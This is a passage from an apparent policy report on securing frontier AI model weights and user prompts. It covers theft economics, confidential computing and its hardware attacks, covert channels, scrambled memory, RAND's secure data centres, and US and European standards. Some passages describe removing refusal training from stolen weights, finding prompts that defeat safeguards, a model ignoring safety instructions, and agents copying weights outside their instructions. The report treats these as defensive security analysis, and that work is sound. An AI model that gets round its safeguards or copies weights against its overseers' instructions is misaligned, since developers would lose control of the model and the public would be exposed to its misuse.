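The thief can also avoid or weaken the model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check prompts and replies on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies only the weights doesn't get them. Others come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. These are part of the weights, but the thief can weaken them with further training, which takes far less computing power than the original training because the model already has the underlying knowledge.

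A developer can make a stolen model less useful by removing hazardous material from the training data. The thief would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge. However, developers cannot easily remove everything useful for a cyberattack without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

The weights are also a starting point for new models. *CloakLM* notes that a competitor could fine-tune a stolen model or sell access to it. A thief could also use it to produce unlimited training data for other models, including full reasoning traces. Seeing how the model calculates each answer can also help the thief look for prompts that would defeat the safeguards on the developer's own service.

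### What a thief still needs

Copying stolen weights costs almost nothing, but running the model can be very expensive. The thief's spending depends on how many copies of the model it needs to run. These running costs qualify IAPS's claim that adversaries can easily deploy stolen weights, and *CloakLM*'s claim that a competitor could serve them at "negligible marginal cost".

A server with eight accelerators, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has about 1.5 terabytes in total, enough for the terabyte model's weights and some KV cache. A small hacking team might need only a few such servers, while a company that wanted to sell the model to millions of people would need a data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas was running an estimated 100,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts in December 2025. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site could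 power about 50,000 chips, enough for roughly 6,000 copies of the model at eight chips each.

A thief who doesn't already have a large site can't get one quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a site takes 22 to 42 months to go from approval to first operation in the ten countries they studied, which do not include China. By then, developers would probably have released several better models.

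80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. China would have to run a stolen model on chips it could otherwise use for its own models. A state short of chips would therefore find it easier to use stolen weights for a few cyber operations than to build a commercial service around them.

The thief also needs software that can run the model. Open-source serving programs support many common designs, but an unusual architecture or weights prepared for a different kind of chip could take skilled engineers weeks or months to get working. The thief would want the tokeniser too, a small file that converts text into the numbers the model processes. Major Chinese developers have people who can do this work. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them are staying there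 to work. A criminal gang would probably find the work much harder.

### How long a stolen model stays useful

The strongest reason to think weight theft matters less than it seems is that models go out of date quickly. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models. If those models trail the American frontier by six and a half months, a thief could wait that long and get something similar for free.

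Suppose that a stolen model is most useful on the day its developer finishes it, and that its advantage then falls steadily to zero over 6.5 months. A thief who starts using it d months later gets (1 − d ÷ 6.5)² of the total benefit. The fraction is squared because delay reduces both the time left and the advantage the thief starts with. A thief who needs two months to steal the weights and get them running receives about 48 per cent of the benefit, and one who needs four months, 15 per cent. The six-month compressed transfer that Brown and colleagues modelled would leave the thief with less than 1 per cent.

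Because a frontier model loses value quickly, a limit on outgoing data can protect most of that value even if it only slows the theft down. But an attacker who stays inside a developer's network for years can start copying each new model soon after its training ends, so rapid decay shifts value from single thefts to long-term access.

The figure of six and a half months is also an average across dozens of tests, and the gap may be wider or narrower for the abilities an attacker wants. Attackers may already have a free alternative for cyberattacks. According to Mint, the security company Irregular found that a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai could carry out complex cyberattacks in controlled simulations. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored safety instructions. An attacker who can use such a model has less reason to steal one, although the best closed models may still succeed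 where it fails.

The gap may also depend partly on distillation. If Chinese developers have kept close by training their models on the answers of American ones, blocking this could widen the gap, and a stolen model would then stay useful for longer.

In some cases, most clearly cyber operations, a few months would be enough to do lasting damage. A thief with the model used in Anthropic's pilot programme could have looked for the same software flaws as the participants before the owners repaired them, then used one to install a hidden way back into a network. That access could last after the flaw was repaired and the model was outdated, since Chinese state-sponsored hackers have remained undetected in critical American networks for months or even years, according to IAPS. An early theft would take away much of the time that a slow release gives defenders to prepare.

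Automated AI research could also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to him, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. CBS News notes that AI can't yet fully improve itself, although Anthropic has warned that this could happen before people are ready.

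Suppose a stolen model let a developer do nine months of research in six. The developer would keep the results after the model went out of date, so it would still be three months further ahead than without the theft. That would close almost half of a gap of six and a half months. But experiments need accelerators as well as ideas, so a developer short of chips would probably gain less. The case that a stolen model would help cyber operations is stronger, because they need less hardware and models have already found real flaws.

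80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". A month matters to a hacking campaign that can begin within days, but much less to a company that would need two years to build a data centre.

### When a small leak is worth more

A more valuable model attracts more determined thieves, but it doesn't make every leak from a data centre more serious. By the same simple calculation, a clue that raises the chance of stealing the weights is worth that increase multiplied by the weights' value. If learning which building holds the weights raised the chance from 5 to 6 per cent, the clue would be worth $5 million for weights worth $500 million, and $50 million for weights worth $5 billion. A clue that doesn't change the chance of theft is worth nothing to the attacker, however valuable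 the weights are.

A weight thief learns almost nothing from a refusal on a busy chatbot, but an encryption key or an administrator's password can make theft considerably more likely. Even a slow covert channel that could leak one therefore becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more valuable.

Algorithmic knowledge can be valuable even if it never leads to a theft of weights. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, points out that a stolen algorithmic secret could speed up an adversary's research or help it plan more effective sabotage.

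Mint describes two recent criminal cases involving secrets of this kind. In early October, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. A recording of one meeting could reveal a training method that took months to develop. In January, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Neither case involved a leak through shared hardware.

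Users' conversations can also become more sensitive as models improve, because people give better models more important work. Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers who each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express. Companies that spend this much may be using Claude on their own software, contracts and plans. A leaked prompt from one of them could be valuable to a competitor, even one with no use for the weights.

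## Isolation, encryption and their limits

Developers can keep weights encrypted in storage and prompts encrypted on the network, but a chip normally has to work on the decrypted versions. Cryptographic methods can compute on data without revealing it, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude. At that rate, a reply that now takes five seconds would take between eight minutes and 14 hours.

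In confidential computing, the chip decrypts data only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware blocks every other program, including the operating system and the data centre's management tools, from accessing the memory in this part of the computer.

### From encrypted weights to an encrypted reply

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for serving a model this way. (Pattern Labs is the security company now called Irregular.) In outline, it works like this:

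1. The developer encrypts the finished model and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A thief who copies the file gets a terabyte of unreadable data.
2. A server in the data centre starts a small program, the loader, inside a TEE. The hardware computes a hash of the software it is running, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software.
3. The hardware signs the hashes to produce the attestation. The loader also creates a temporary pair of keys. One encrypts messages and can be public, while the other decrypts them and stays in the TEE. The loader sends the attestation and the public key to a key server.
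4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the loader's public key and sends it back. Other programs on the server may see this message, but they can't read it.
5. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators. A user's device can check an attestation too, then encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can read it.
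6. The accelerators run the model in protected memory, and the TEE encrypts the reply before it leaves.

Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected area. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that hardware firewalls keep the host's operating system and administrators out of this area, and that data is encrypted when it crosses the link from the processor. Data sent to accelerators without these features has to cross that link unencrypted.

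Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a companion post, describes a version the company was developing for such chips. The loader runs on its own virtual machine. Most of the serving software, which may change often, runs outside that machine and sends requests to the loader. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. Anthropic admitted that the technology for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators was not yet well established. In the meantime, it would rely on its hosts to secure their buildings and the software that separates virtual machines.

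Anthropic called the post an early sketch. A year later, Gekker and colleagues wrote that Amazon and Anthropic, and Microsoft and OpenAI, were still working to bring confidential computing to their production services.

### What it protects, and from whom

The design can protect a developer's weights and a user's prompts from the company that runs the servers, but a service may protect only one of them. If the cloud company decrypts the lawyer's prompt at its gateway before passing it to the TEE, the company can read the contract but not the weights. Protecting the contract as well requires keeping the prompt encrypted until it reaches the TEE.

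Anthropic's version decrypts prompts on a separate server as well as in the loader. The server turns the decrypted text into tokens and encrypts them before the loader receives them. That server needs as much protection as the loader, but the post doesn't explain how Anthropic would secure it.

Users may want protection from the developer too. Attestation proves which program is running, but that program might record every prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting all parties read the loader's source code. They also suggest a build process that always produces the same program from the same source code, so each party can build its own copy and compare it with the one running.

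With complete privacy, the developer would lose the logs it uses to catch distillation. Anthropic suggests that the loader could run only prompts that a safety classifier had signed. If the classifier also ran in a TEE, it could check prompts without showing them to staff. A distillation campaign spread over thousands of accounts would still be hard for it to detect, since that requires comparing many customers' requests.

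The design also makes the key server an attractive target, because a short key unlocks a terabyte of weights. A key service run by the cloud company that hosts the model is the most convenient option, but it gives the host control of both the encrypted weights and the key. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also change the rules on who may decrypt the weights. The developer can instead run the key server on its own machine or inside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the TEE. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

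Developers must also withdraw approval from old versions of the loader. Otherwise, an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, wait for it to pass the key server's check, and then use the flaw to get the weights.

The design doesn't protect copies of the weights elsewhere, such as unencrypted backups or training checkpoints. Forough and colleagues point out that protecting an AI agent's model doesn't automatically protect the tools and memory stores it uses. For example, an agent that searches the web for a clause from the lawyer's contract sends part of the contract out of the TEE.

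### What it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the performance of a server containing eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with confidential computing on and off. With well-configured software, the protection reduced the amount of work the server could do by about 1 to 3 per cent. With standard serving software, the loss could reach 30 to 40 per cent. Training a model on all eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower with the protection on.

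The GPUs calculated just as fast with the protection on, and the delays came from communication. Sending a command from the processor to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a simplified test, a model needed about 181 commands for each step of its reply, and sending them one at a time made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4 per cent.

The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to reduce, because the system has to encrypt every byte. A model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Training slowed down more because it involves much more of this traffic.

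Configuration therefore makes a large commercial difference. A developer that loses 3 per cent of its capacity needs about 3 per cent more servers to handle the same demand, while one that loses 35 per cent needs about 54 per cent more (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

*CloakLM* cites delays of about 10 to 20 per cent from confidential computing and says that most AI services run without it as a result. A survey reported by VentureBeat found that 18 per cent of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57 per cent were piloting it. Both can be true, because an organisation may use the technology for some of its work but not to serve AI models.

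The low overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured may not hold for a frontier service. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA, which reports similar results, sells the chips. They tested only one server, and their largest model had 397 billion weights. They did not measure traffic between servers, such as the KV caches that many large services send from one group of GPUs to another.

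In the study, the encrypted link between the processor and each GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second. At that rate, moving a cache as large as the 10-gigabyte example in *Vesta* off one GPU would take about a second. Splitting the cache between several GPUs would shorten the delay, but the study doesn't show how long the whole transfer would take. Forough and colleagues list the performance of protected GPUs at the scale of large language models as an open problem.

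### Attackers who can touch the machine

Confidential computing is much weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported on TEE.fail, an attack that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

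The attack exploits a weakness in how Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can work out secrets from repetitions. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel adopted the weaker method partly so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

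The most damaging result was the theft of an attestation key from an Intel machine that had all its security updates. An attacker with this key can sign a false statement that any computer is running approved software inside a TEE. The team also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine, which let them run AI work without protection while appearing to run it securely.

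A false attestation could cause a key server to release the key that decrypts a model's weights. The attacker might not have to enter the developer's data centre, because it could steal an attestation key from a server it had bought. The developer can prevent this by also checking which machine is requesting the key. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying the machine's location or keeping a list of approved processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. These checks suit a frontier developer, which knows which servers it rents, better than a blockchain network that anyone can join.

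The attacker would then have to tamper with a server on the approved list, which would be easier for a data centre technician than for an outsider.

Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the threats their products are meant to stop. According to SC Media, neither company plans to issue a fix. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix, but notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack. Tenants therefore still have to trust the operator to guard the machines, though many use confidential computing to avoid trusting it.

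NVIDIA promotes a design in which a developer's model runs on a customer's premises, with the customer controlling its own data and the developer keeping exclusive control of the weights. This is riskier for the developer than using a guarded cloud site, because a dishonest customer would have as much time with the hardware as it wanted.

Guards can't stop an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one against Milan, an older generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. The researchers exploited flaws in the chip's security processor to extract a root secret that underlies its attestation keys. A machine can therefore prove it is up to date and still be insecure. A developer could refuse to release weights to processors of that generation, but would first need to know about the flaws.

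The weights are also unencrypted in GPU memory. *CloakLM* and Red Hat both describe a system that restricts access to decrypted data rather than encrypting it there. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they did not audit the system's security. Someone who got past the access restrictions with a hardware probe could read the weights, although GPU memory is harder to reach than ordinary server memory because manufacturers put it in the same package as the GPU.

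### What encrypted memory leaves visible

Encryption hides the numbers a model uses, but not when the model runs or for how long. A 400-token reply takes about 400 decode steps whether or not the memory is encrypted. A trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't stop a customer from timing a shared cache or a network observer from measuring encrypted packets, because neither needs to read the protected memory.

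In NVIDIA's system, encrypted data travels between the processor and the GPU through memory outside the TEE. The operator can't read the data there, but could in principle record when each transfer happens and how large it is. Asad and Grunseid also found that confidential computing did not increase the GPUs' energy use, and sometimes reduced it slightly, so the operator may still be able to tell from power draw when the model is busy.

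When confidential computing is on, NVIDIA GPUs disable detailed profiling and some precise timers because they could leak information. Asad and Grunseid could still time their work using another counter on the GPU or an ordinary clock. Many of the attacks from neighbouring programs would not need the disabled tools, because the attacker measures delays in its own work. *Behind Bars* left open whether confidential computing would stop leaks between MIG partitions.

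*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) explains why such signals need separate treatment. The paper proposes a gateway for checking whether data centres comply with future international agreements on AI. Taps on the cables hash all the data going in and out, so an inspector can later ask for the originals and check that they match the hashes.

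Hashes would not reveal a message hidden in the timing of packets, so the gateway also has to remove timing signals, analogue signals and data hidden in packet headers. The researchers expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The device would hide signals from someone watching the network, but not from a program sharing a chip inside the building.

### Reserved chips and scrambled memory

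A developer can avoid many of these leaks by reserving whole accelerators. This costs frontier developers little or nothing extra because their models fill the chips anyway. But NVIDIA's MIG can divide a GPU into up to seven partitions, so a company whose small model needs only one could pay about seven times as much for the whole chip.

Song and colleagues found a leak even between separate GPUs in one server. To reduce leaks between neighbours, operators can also use placement rules that keep tenants who don't trust one another on different servers or memory controllers. These rules don't protect a tenant from the operator, or one user of a shared model from another.

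These measures may not protect the weights from machines elsewhere on the network either. *CloakLM* cites an attack called TunnelS, in which a host that isn't running the model copies the GPU's memory over the link between the GPU and the processor while that link is idle. Another attack, Hermes, reconstructed models exactly by recording the data that crossed the link.

A stolen copy of GPU memory is useful because standard software stores weights in large, continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. An attacker can use these patterns to work out where each layer begins and ends. *CloakLM* shuffles the layers, scatters the weights across the GPU's memory and limits the link speed available to a thief. The serving software keeps a map of where everything is, so the model runs at close to its normal speed. The method needs no new hardware and can be used alongside confidential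 computing.

The paper describes the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", because the weights are still in memory and an attacker who gets the map can put them back in order. If the software scattered a terabyte of weights in two-megabyte pieces, there would be 500,000 pieces. Recording the position of each would take about 19 bits, so the map would take up about 1.2 megabytes. If a malicious program could read the map, it could send it through a covert channel in the GH200's driver in about 20 minutes.

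A thief might also reassemble the pieces without the map by working out which ones fit together. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke a different method, ArrowCloak, which disguises weights before sending them to an untrusted GPU, by using mathematical patterns in the disguised weights. This is a reason to test such methods against attackers who know exactly how they work, though it does not prove that *CloakLM* has the same weakness.

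### Hardware built to hold weights

Even the best TEEs depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious option, the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and run the model inside the same case. It would have no operating system or drivers, and would accept only a few kinds of request, such as a request to run the model.

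One proposed design stores the weights in a separate memory that can be written only once. Fixed pathways would let the chip use the weights in its calculations without copying them into the memory that holds prompts and replies. A second circuit would check for invalid operations, and the device could erase its contents if somebody tried to open it.

Banks and other companies already use tamper-resistant modules to protect encryption keys, but those contain much simpler chips than an AI accelerator. Firms estimate that developing tamper resistance strong enough to stop a highly capable state would take 18 months to four years. Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is several years away from production. They suggest aiming to keep the loss of performance below 10 per cent.

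A chip with so few functions would also be inflexible. A developer that changed its model's architecture might need new hardware, a serious drawback when models go out of date within months. Customers could also still distil the model from its answers. The module might make this harder by hiding the model's reasoning, limiting the detail in its output, or adding noise, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the answers don't reveal too much.

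The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among AI security priorities for importance, and the secure weight module eighth.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026, RAND proposed building entire data centres around similar principles. These secure inference data centres would run trained models at SL5 and protect weights, algorithms and inference data from the most capable states.

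The design divides the system into partitions, so that someone who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. Data passes between the partitions under rules that engineers have checked by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design follows its specification in every case instead of testing a sample.

Formal verification is practical only for fairly simple components. Gekker and colleagues think it is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors, and RAND proposes purpose-built parts with as few features as possible. A proof also covers only the properties in the specification. Engineers might prove that a component never sends out weights, but if the specification doesn't cover timing, the component's timing could still reveal when the model is busy.

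RAND also uses data diodes, network links that can physically carry data in only one direction. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains that a firewall can't give the same guarantee, because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software could change its rules. If no data can leave a system, even an attacker who controls it can't extract its secrets.

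A data centre that serves users can't guarantee that no data leaves the site, because it has to send replies. It needs at least one link for incoming prompts and another for outgoing replies. A malicious program inside could still hide stolen data in the replies, so the developer would also have to limit outgoing data.

These protections restrict what the site can do. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as the main constraints. An agent that searches the web or works with outside software must constantly exchange data in both directions, so it would be hard to run behind one-way links. Fixed software would make it slower to adopt new models or more efficient serving methods, and restricted access would complicate repairs. RAND therefore recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

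RAND says that operators could build such a site now with proven technologies, and recommends that they start on detailed designs and prototypes. A month earlier, Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work at RAND, wrote that achieving SL5 would take at least five years. Both may be right, since a site that uses proven technologies still has to be designed, built and tested. The claim that it would withstand the most capable states will remain untested until somebody builds a prototype and attacks it.

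Even with a secure inference site, the safety of the weights would depend on security at the training site. If the developer kept a readable copy there under ordinary security, a thief would target that site instead.

### Defences against each kind of leak

The table roughly compares the defences, assuming each works as intended. None stops a customer from distilling a model through its answers or an employee from remembering how the developer trained it.

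| Defence | Weights | Algorithmic knowledge | Content of inference data | Signs of model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Strong against the host's software; weaker against physical attacks | Protects the architecture while the model runs | Strong if prompts stay encrypted until they reach the TEE | Little protection |
| Reserved accelerators and placement rules | Keep co-tenants away, but not the operator | Little protection | Keep co-tenants away, but not the operator | Reduce leaks through shared hardware, but not through the network |
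| Scrambled memory (*CloakLM*) | Makes a stolen copy harder to use | Hides some of the architecture | Not designed for this | Not designed for this |
| Secure weight module | Potentially very strong, but years away | Could protect the architecture | Could protect data inside the module | Reply length and timing may still be visible |
| RAND's secure inference data centre | Designed for SL5, but untested | Protects algorithms kept on site | Designed for SL5, but untested | Fewer outsiders can observe the system |
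| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down a theft | Little protection | Little protection | No protection |
| Separate caches and padding | No protection | Little protection | Stop users from testing for one another's prompts | Make lengths and topics harder to infer |

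## Standards, procurement rules and export controls

Most of these defences are voluntary. A government can make them compulsory by passing a law, refusing to buy from companies that don't use them, or making them a condition of chip export licences. All three work better with a written standard, because the law, contract or licence has to specify what a data centre must do.

The older rules protect particular kinds of information. Guo and Tomlinson list several that call for isolating data, including European and Californian privacy law, US health-privacy law and the US rules on controlled unclassified information. A patient's record pasted into a chatbot therefore has some legal protection. A lawyer's merger agreement may contain little personal data, so its protection depends mainly on the contract with the chatbot company. Most of the newer rules written for AI deal first with protecting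 model weights.

### The standards of 2026

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, such as requiring two people to approve a sensitive action. US government systems and many companies use it. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by adding or tightening controls.

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a frontier training site and recommends overlays for AI data centres. Many existing controls still apply, but some are designed for an ordinary data centre, where the operator can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, over links with no inspection point. The study covers only sites with one owner and one tenant, deliberately excluding co-tenants.

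RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the NIST catalogue to protect weights from organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and are designed so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. They are voluntary unless a customer requires them. Some would also protect prompts, because the same server often holds both prompts and weights. But a standard written to protect weights would not necessarily require separating customers' KV caches, which contain no weights.

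Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), of the SL5 Task Force, published a first draft of another overlay, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for defending against the most capable attackers. The task force is a non-profit group that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This overlay is also voluntary, and it covers weights, research, and the prompts and outputs of protected models.

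Its network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and run only tested and signed code. Each enclave must be in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives. The surrounding rooms block radio signals and filter the power supply to prevent secrets from leaking through electromagnetic emissions or the power line. Only specially vetted staff may enter without an escort, and they must always do so in pairs.

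The developer chooses the limit on outgoing data. If it wants a terabyte of weights to take ten years to leave, the whole enclave can send out about 25,000 bits per second, or roughly one page of English text every second. A thousand AI agents that each wrote 50 tokens per second would produce about 17 gigabytes of text a day, some 60 times the limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's hidden reasoning before its output leaves the enclave, which would also withhold the material most valuable to anyone trying to distil the model.

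Compressing the weights would weaken the limit. If a thief could make them 14 times smaller, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, the ten years would shrink to less than nine months.

This design keeps outside tenants off the network and out of the secure rooms, although other parts of the building may have different uses. It also rules out serving the public from that network. The draft is mainly for a developer whose best models do AI research inside the company, where they may be worth more than they would earn from customers. RAND's secure inference data centres, by contrast, would accept prompts through tightly controlled links.

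Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise the draft considerably. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states. If those links are too risky, developers may have to give up training one model across several sites. Current accelerators also fall short of the draft's requirements. For example, the draft requires the accelerator to control the isolation of its own memory, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host processor to help with this.

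NIST's own draft, SP 800-239, covers both weights and inference data, and it discusses co-tenants more than the other American documents do. Guo and Tomlinson list leaks between tenants, side channels, and attacks through power and heat. Their recommendations are much more general. They include confidential computing and monitoring for unusual access, but not clearing accelerator memory between tenants or putting tenants who distrust each other on separate servers.

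The NIST draft leaves the building, its staff and the supply chain to a separate project, so it mostly excludes threats from a colocation neighbour or a technician with a key, although it discusses insiders as a threat. NIST intends to base later guidelines on this analysis, which is voluntary for private companies. It took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

Voluntary NIST documents can become binding through contracts. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that US procurement rules already require contractors to follow SP 800-53, and that NIST's AI draft could enter contracts in the same way. It adds that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but places most of the measures on operators.

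The European standards body ETSI gives more specific instructions on sharing in TS 104 033, which covers models, datasets, training and inference on AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). Shared accelerators should isolate users and their workloads from one another, and each tenant should have its own encryption keys. The platform should also detect attempts to extract information through a model's answers. An ETSI specification is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. The isolation requirement also doesn't specify how much leakage is acceptable, which matters because MIG partitions isolate tenants' memory but still leak timing information.

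In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that act outside their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents with little supervision. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses, and they single out the copying of weights as a concern.

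The practices call a significant action that an agent takes without instruction a "control incident". If an outsider tricks an agent into copying weights, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions, so the theft is primarily an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Investigators may therefore need the agent's prompts and reasoning to tell which kind of incident occurred. This is a reason to log them, although the logs are themselves sensitive.

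### Separation in government clouds

FedRAMP High, the federal cloud standard that Claude for Government meets, draws on the NIST catalogue of security controls. It protects an agency's unclassified data, including prompts, and applies to cloud companies that want to sell to the agency. It does not generally require them to give each agency its own chips.

SC-4, a control in NIST's high-security baseline, requires a system to prevent information from passing between users through shared resources, such as memory that one user has finished with. It is meant to prevent flaws like LeftoverLocals, but NIST says it does not cover covert channels. Another control, SC-31, requires an organisation to look for such channels and estimate their speed, but it is not in the high-security baseline. A cloud service could therefore meet that baseline without anyone measuring how fast two tenants could signal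 to each other through a GPU.

The Defense Department's cloud rules go further. Impact Level 5, the level GenAI.mil is cleared for, generally requires physical separation from tenants outside the federal government. Federal tenants may share machines if software keeps them apart. So a private company should not be running code on the same machine as a Pentagon chatbot, but another federal agency might be. Impact Level 6, which covers data classified up to secret, requires infrastructure dedicated to classified work.

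These rules protect the government's information. They protect a developer's weights only incidentally, when a copy of the model runs on the government system, and do not protect copies of the same model in commercial data centres.

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address insiders, supply-chain attacks and theft, and it covers model weights because the Act's definition of AI includes them. The department can apply the framework to suppliers through its contracts. How far the framework protects one tenant of a shared data centre from another will depend on the contract terms.

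### Who may rent, and where weights may go

Export and trade rules can control who has access to a model, and where. Shah and Feldman describe two attempts under President Biden. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify who uses their servers to train AI, much as banks check their customers. Operators would have known more about their tenants, although tenants would not have learned about one another. The proposal covered access to computing power and set no security standard for weights or prompts. It probably would not have applied to a landlord that rents out only floor space.

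A rule issued in January 2025 restricted where companies could store certain model weights and which safeguards the data centres needed. One safeguard was to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. That would have prevented leaks between MIG partitions and between different tenants' GPUs in one server, but by itself it would not have kept another tenant's servers out of the next rack.

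In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Shah and Feldman describe both the weights rule and the customer-identification proposal as effectively dead.

A third measure would have restricted the sale of Chinese equipment for US data centres. It might have protected both weights and prompts, but it would not have addressed the risk from co-tenants. The Trump administration shelved it in early 2026, along with other restrictions on Chinese technology, to avoid antagonising Beijing after a dispute over rare earths. Some narrower limits remain, and Mondaq reports that US agencies are banning certain foreign-made equipment used in data centres, partly through a Federal Communications Commission list.

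Much of the US government's influence over data centre security abroad comes from its control of chip exports. Companies need a US licence to send advanced accelerators to many countries, and the Commerce Department can attach security conditions. In November 2025 it authorised companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips each. The companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the announcement described only in general terms. Because conditions are set for each deal, they can differ between sites, and outsiders may not learn whether they restrict other tenants of the same data centre.

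IAPS suggests using such licences to discourage data centres from buying components made in China. A licence gives the government more leverage before the chips arrive than afterwards, when it can threaten to withhold future shipments but can't easily take back chips already delivered.

### The reach of an operator's home government

A country can claim authority over a data centre on its soil, and the operator's home country can claim authority over the operator. The United States and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored abroad. A government that builds a data centre at home may therefore share legal power over it with another state.

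*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information and covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, together worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment, which the study uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 per cent of total investment, although information about Chinese projects is scarce.

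The researchers combined this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. With 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent added, American authorities could have a legal claim over about 76 per cent of global capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76). If the true American share abroad were half as large, the total would still be about 65 per cent, because most of it comes from data centres in the United States.

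The figures for individual countries are much less certain. The study identifies no operator for 36 per cent of the investment, and its data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom. Its estimate that foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of the investment includes Chinese companies operating in China, so the true foreign share in the data is somewhat lower.

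A government's legal claim does not guarantee it access to prompts. The study's starting list of operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents space for customers' own servers, alongside cloud companies such as Amazon that run the servers themselves. A cloud company may be able to read and hand over an unprotected prompt, while a landlord may only be able to provide physical access to the servers. Confidential computing could limit what the cloud company can hand over. A government may also need the company's cooperation, or an agreement with the host country, to enforce its claim.

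Richardson and colleagues found only five countries with both American and Chinese data centre operators: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. This is consistent with Shah and Feldman's warning about shared buildings in South-East Asia, because Richardson and colleagues recorded who ran each data centre, not who rented space in it.

### Duties on developers

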